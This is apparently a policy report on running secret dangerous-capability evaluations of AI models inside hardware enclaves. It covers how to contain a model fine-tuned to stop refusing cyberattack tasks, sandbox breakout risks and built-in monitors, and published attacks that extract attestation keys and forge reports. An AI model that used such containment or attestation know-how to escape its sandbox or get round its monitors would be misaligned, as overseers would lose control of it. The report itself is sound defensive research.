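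A **joint review team** from both sides could read a small number of transcripts on a screen that they cannot copy from. They would notice problems that nobody had thought to list. But each transcript shows the task as well as the answer, so the developer's staff would learn the evaluator's secret tasks. To avoid this, the evaluator can write five or ten extra tasks that it is willing to disclose, and let the team read only the answers to those. This works only if the model fails on the disclosed tasks in the same way as on the secret ones, which the reviewer model's totals could help confirm.

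The evaluator's staff could also read alone, as AVERI's did in the Gemini pilot, if the developer trusted them not to pass on what they saw. Embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic might be suitable, since the developer already lets them see confidential material.

A sensible session would use most of these remedies. The evaluator would rehearse on a locked open model, start with a short sweep, and look at the reviewer's totals before spending more time. If 60% of the answers were refusals, the evaluator could add demonstrations that comply with such requests and run the sweep again. The joint team would step in only if the totals didn't clearly explain the result. If the score is still low after all this, that is reasonable evidence that the model lacks the skill, though weaker than the same result from an evaluator who could read everything.

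### Containing the elicited model

If the training succeeds, the enclave contains a model that is good at cyberattacks and no longer refuses to carry them out. This model exists only until the session ends, when the software deletes the adapter, but a long reinforcement learning run can last for days.

The evaluator could use the model for real attacks, for example by disguising a bank's actual software as a practice target and collecting a working exploit from the transcripts. The developer cannot check for this directly because the tasks are secret. The enclave should accept only tasks that it hashed before training, so that nobody can put new requests to the unlocked model. It should also withhold the text of any successful attack. Strict release rules that give the evaluator only scores would also keep exploits out of its hands. The reviewer model could also compare the practice targets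 with a list of software in common use.

The model might also try to break out of its sandbox. Training in realistic hacking gives it the tools and practice to do so, and the scoring program has to run whatever it writes. Trask and colleagues recommend removing or tightly limiting the enclave software's ability to send messages out. The developer's model server and the practice targets should also run in separate sandboxes, so that an exploit that takes over a target does not reach the weights or the adapter.

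Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain a model. They suggest that if the model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the program around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That seems optimistic for a training session. The attestation described earlier measures software as it loads, and an exploit can take over a running program without changing the measured file. Training also changes the adapter at every step, so a rule that stopped the machine whenever the model changed would end the session immediately. A hash check could still protect the base weights and the program files, which should stay the same throughout.

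A breakout is harder to notice inside an enclave. The operator of an ordinary server could watch the model's commands and see it probing the network, but an enclave's host sees only encrypted memory and power use. The agreed software therefore needs a built-in monitor that stops the run if anything in the sandbox tries to open a connection or touch a forbidden file. The monitor tells both sides only that it stopped the run. If it fails, the host can still turn off the machine, provided someone notices in time.

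Deleting the adapter does not remove the ability from the developer's model. If sixteen demonstrations unlocked it in the enclave, a customer with access to the developer's fine-tuning API could unlock it with as few. Before the session, the two sides should therefore agree on how long the evaluator will wait to publish the result, so that the developer has time to prevent this.

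## Whether rivals can trust the hardware

Release rules, leak budgets and encrypted checkpoints protect nothing if somebody can read the enclave's memory or sign a false attestation report. Both parties must therefore assume that the host and the chip makers do not collude, and that nobody with physical access to the machine breaks into it. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of large AI models, for example, openly states that it trusts Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and does not try to stop an attacker who taps the memory or swaps a GPU.

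A session on an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs needs signed reports from both companies' chips. Asad and Grunseid explain that such signatures depend on a root of trust, a master key that the manufacturer controls. Intel runs a service that checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, so each company vouches for its own chips. Both companies' chips handle the secrets unencrypted, so requiring two signatures does not make the secrets safer. If each company's chips had a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance of a flaw in at least one company's chips would be almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

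A chip maker could also cheat even if its chips had no flaws. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could in principle produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. The post comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, but does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

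The assumption is weaker when one party has several roles. A developer that hosts the session already has physical access to the machine and needs no accomplice. If it also verifies the attestation reports, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, it doesn't have to break into the enclave. If the rivals are states, the chip makers may belong to one side.

### The attacks of 2025

When a server processor encrypts an enclave's memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and may be able to work out secrets from them. Intel's early enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but protected at most 256 megabytes. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that the same method would seriously slow down a server with terabytes of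 memory.

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness. All three use a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built theirs, called Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros and used it to get into protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. The university warns that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could do this without leaving a trace.

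A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on SGX, an older type of Intel enclave. According to SecurityWeek, the team extracted a machine's key for signing attestation reports, even though the machine had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted.

Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had suggested about $170,000. They extracted Intel's attestation keys again, and this time could also forge reports for TDX, the newer Intel enclave that protects a whole virtual machine. They took signing keys from an enclave on a recent AMD processor too.

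Most relevant to a training session, the researchers ran GPU programs with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own. Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. GPUs that support confidential computing include the H100, which the Gemini pilot used, and the H200, B100 and B200.

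None of the three makers promised a fix for TEE.fail. Responding to the earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind. It recommended an extra integrity mode on newer processors as a defence against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists processors of those generations as affected by the later attack and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because it, too, considers such physical attacks outside what its protections cover. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

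Better encryption would require new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The two sides should also ignore the makers' marketing. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although all three makers exclude physical attacks.

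Some attacks need only software, not physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP, its current type of enclave. The attacker has to run outdated firmware on the chip, but can then use the secret to derive keys for newer versions. The chip would look up to date to an evaluator who checked the firmware version, as recommended earlier. A session should therefore avoid that generation of processors.

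As far as these papers show, nobody has published an equivalent theft of Nvidia's own keys, but this is weak evidence that the GPUs are safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### What a forged report would do

A developer with a stolen attestation key can use an ordinary server to forge a report that passes all the evaluator's checks. The report contains the expected measurement m, the evaluator's random number n, and a public key pk whose private key the developer holds. The evaluator then encrypts its test tasks, demonstrations and scoring program with pk, so the developer can read them all.

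The developer can also invent the result. It might report that the model solved 4 of the 50 cyberattack tasks both before and after training, regardless of the real scores. The evaluator's other checks would not help much. For example, if the evaluator had hidden a made-up fact among the demonstrations, the developer could train the model properly, let it learn the fact, and change only the cyberattack score. The public log would then permanently record a false result.

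An evaluator with a stolen key would get the weights, since the developer's key exchange would deliver them directly to the evaluator's server. The release rule would not prevent this, because the software that enforces it would not be running. The evaluator could also falsely claim that training had raised the score from 4 to 35.

A false result is easier to correct than a leak. If the developer disputes the score of 35, the two sides can repeat the session on another company's hardware with a different host, but they can't make stolen weights or exposed test tasks secret again. They should therefore choose the hardware mainly for how well it protects secrets.

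Guarding the real machine does not prevent this kind of forgery, because an attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and pass that server off as the guarded one. Goodin quotes Daniel Genkin, a TEE.fail researcher, as saying that users cannot tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

### Accepting only known machines

Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a partial solution. Every processor that supports these enclaves has a unique identifier, and the maker's certificate ties the attestation key to that identifier, so a report forged with a stolen key still carries the identifier of the processor the key came from. If a cloud company signs a list of the processors in its buildings, the evaluator can reject any report from a processor not on the list. In Sakurai's tests, this check took about 5 milliseconds.

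Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD can give a cloud company keys that show which company a report came from, but Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get them. Chuang and colleagues also recommend accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. This is easy for a single session, since the two sides could write down the processor's identifier when they install the machine and accept no other.

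A list doesn't protect against someone who can physically reach a listed machine, a case that Sakurai leaves to the organisation running that machine. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest chip maker, who could certify a new key under any identifier.

Checking a chip's location is less precise. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, describe a method that measures how quickly a chip answers an encrypted message. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the sender is at most

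d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An answer within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 150 kilometres away. This could show that a machine is in the right country, but a rented room across the street from the data centre would pass as well.

### Where to put the machine

The choice of site decides who can touch the hardware, and so which secret is at greater risk.

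| Site | Secret most exposed | Who could attack | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Test tasks and demonstrations | Developer's staff | Evaluator's own guards beside a sealed machine |
| Evaluator's premises | Weights | Evaluator's staff | Developer's guards and a very slow outgoing connection |
| Commercial cloud | Both | Cloud staff, or a government that compels them | A host with no stake in either side, and a signed list of its processors |
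| Neutral guarded site | Both | Chip makers, suppliers, or guards who collude | Joint purchase, installation and guarding |

If an enclave on the evaluator's premises failed completely, the developer would in effect have handed over its weights, so most developers will prefer to host the session themselves. The evaluator would then be in much the same position as with a fine-tuning API if the enclave failed. But an evaluator that trusts a weak enclave may bring tasks it would never have sent to an API, and so lose more than it would have without the enclave.

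Guards and seals make physical attacks harder. Harack and colleagues distinguish tamper-resistant hardware, which is difficult to modify, from tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has modified it. Tamper evidence is particularly useful here because software may show no sign of an attack. Goodin reports that one version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, so guards would also have to search bags. The guards should stay until the software has shut the enclave down, because anyone left alone with the machine before then could attack it.

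Both sides would also want to inspect the machine before sealing it. Inspectors could look for extra devices around the memory and record the identifiers of the processor and GPUs. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's stored security information at installation, in case somebody copied it during delivery. Cameras could then watch the seals. Harack and colleagues warn that monitoring equipment can also have vulnerabilities. An evaluator should be wary of a power sensor whose readings go to the developer, for the reasons given earlier.

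A slow connection is a simpler precaution. Gloria Z notes that a cable's limited capacity can prevent a large leak even after the security software has failed. If the only line out of the room carries 1,000 bits per second, copying GLM-5.1's weights at 8 bits per parameter would take about 189 years. Copying the evaluator's sixteen demonstrations, which total about 128 kilobytes, would take only 17 minutes. A slow line therefore protects the developer far better than the evaluator, whose secrets are small enough to leak by almost any route. It also works only if guards stop people from carrying out disks.

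In a commercial cloud, neither party can normally touch the machine. Goodin calls the physical protection at Amazon, Microsoft and Google extremely robust, but says it is unclear whether a government could compel these companies to attack their own enclaves. A cloud company would be unlikely to let a customer post guards in its building, so the two sides would have to rely on the company's signed list of processors and its reputation.

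A neutral site allows more checks but takes more work. The two parties could buy the machine together, install it in a locked room at a university or a standards body, and each keep a guard there. This seems excessive for one evaluation. If several developers and evaluators shared the site, the cost would be easier to justify, but the site would also become a more attractive target.

### Rival companies

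Trask and colleagues argue that present enclaves are good enough for companies because the host has little to gain from an attack and much to lose. The chip makers' position is similar, since they leave physical security to whoever runs the machine.

Security researchers have good reasons to object. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, told Goodin that protection from people with physical access is the entire point of an enclave. Chuang and colleagues tell users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. An enclave that is safe only with a trustworthy host may seem to add little to an ordinary contract with that host.

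An enclave still reduces the number of people who could steal what is inside. On an ordinary server, any administrator with the right password could copy the demonstrations remotely, and so could a hacker who stole that password. With an enclave, a thief normally has to find an unpatched flaw or get into the building and open the machine. A rival company that wanted to open a machine in a third party's data centre would have to bribe or deceive staff there, and would risk prosecution if anyone talked.

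A session in an independent cloud therefore seems reasonable for two companies under contract. The contract should name the host and the processor, set the oldest firmware that either side will accept, and forbid maintenance during the session. It should also require the host to report any interruption and keep records of who entered the room. A developer that already lets embedded evaluators work with confidential material would probably take no greater risk than it does now.

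The same argument fails if one of the companies is the host. That company can then carry out the attack for less than $1,000, working in private for as long as it likes. Unless the other company can put its own guards beside the machine, it should assume the host could learn everything in the enclave. The contract may deter the host from trying, but the evaluator would probably never find out whether the host had tried.

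Even in an independent cloud, the evaluator can reduce its worst possible loss by bringing only some of its test tasks. With 25 of its 50 tasks, it could still recognise a jump from 8% to 70%.

### Rival states

When the rivals are states, the main problem is trusting the chip makers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If a Chinese institute tested an American model on their chips, it would have to trust that the US government had not obtained the companies' signing keys or asked them for a hidden flaw. An American institute would have the same worry about chips and attestation services from China. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on hardware makers based in one country is probably unacceptable, and that collusion and secret backdoors are plausible when national security is at stake.

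A state can also break an enclave without the maker's help. Gloria Z says an attacker in a treaty dispute could fairly easily extract keys physically, and notes that the state under inspection has physical access to the chips. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in confidential computing and use them to steal data or falsify results. They doubt that the technology is robust enough for agreements between states, and call for more research on its limits and on separate ways to monitor the hardware.

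Governments have already used enclaves when less was at stake, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute did in the Gemini pilot. Singapore and Google are not rivals, and national security probably did not depend on keeping the institute's prompts secret.

#### Checking the chips

Harack and colleagues explain why it is hard for rival states to establish trust in the hardware by inspecting it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors who destroy one chip to examine it can't prove that the next is identical. Watching the factory make the chips would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so those companies and their governments would probably refuse.

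Random selection helps a little, because a session needs only a few GPUs. Suppose a maker has put a backdoor in 10% of a large stock, and the two states pick eight GPUs at random for the machine and twenty more for destructive inspection. The machine has a 57% chance of containing at least one altered GPU (1 − 0.9⁸), but the inspectors have an 88% chance of destroying at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). This would deter a maker only if the inspectors could recognise the alteration, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reconstruct an advanced chip's whole design through destructive inspection. Random selection doesn't help if every chip's design contains the same flaw.

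Harack and colleagues describe a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which would put a secure processor next to the AI chip so that secrecy doesn't depend on the GPU. The secure processor would apply the agreed rules to the AI chip's activity and encrypt certain kinds of data before they leave. In an elicitation session, a GPU with a backdoor could still read the evaluator's demonstrations but would have no direct way to send them out.

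The secure processor could be much simpler than a GPU, and inspectors can reliably image simple chips made with older methods. A dishonest GPU could still falsify the score, so the two sides would want to repeat some calculations on another maker's chips. Harack and colleagues note that encrypting outgoing data does not stop leaks through side channels, such as the power signals described earlier. They also call flexHEG more speculative than confidential computing, which is already on sale.

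The secure boundary could surround a single chip or a pod, which is a group of chips that work together. Harack and colleagues generally favour a pod, since the most important models need more than one chip. If every GPU had its own boundary, data would have to be encrypted whenever it passed between two of them. Inside a single sealed enclosure around an eight-GPU machine, the GPUs could exchange data at full speed, and the inspectors would have one outgoing connection to check.

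The states could also send each chip an encrypted challenge every few seconds, so that nobody could remove a chip and modify it unnoticed. This works only if nobody has copied the chip's key, and Harack and colleagues suggest installing the hardware in front of inspectors to make copying less likely. AI chips often fail on their own, so a missing answer would be a reason to inspect the machine but wouldn't prove cheating.

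#### A shared data centre

In one of their schemes, Harack and colleagues include a data centre that both states have verified and that can run private computations. They judge rules about AI development in data centres unverifiable today, but think that states could verify them within a few years with a serious effort. Verifying such rules is a much larger task than testing one model in an elicitation session, which requires only one machine that both states trust. Treaty inspectors have to account for nearly all of a country's computing. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could reach the strictest computing limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days.

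Gloria Z is fairly optimistic about enclaves in the long run. The post describes their security problems as numerous but fixable, and cites projects such as OpenTitan that publish chip designs for anyone to inspect. Companies already sell private AI services that depend on enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to fix many of the same problems. But Gloria Z expects these companies to gain little from defending against the most capable attackers, and considers the hardware makers' control of the keys the hardest problem.

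The researchers who have examined enclaves for agreements between states agree that current ones are not enough, though they expect the technology to become useful. Until it improves, rival states could still hold a limited session in a jointly guarded room. Each would bring only what it could accept losing, such as an older model and a set of tasks that the evaluator plans to retire. The machine would have no outside connection, and the guards would read the agreed scores from a screen. Both sides could then watch the machine being destroyed, so neither would have to rely on the chips to erase their memory.
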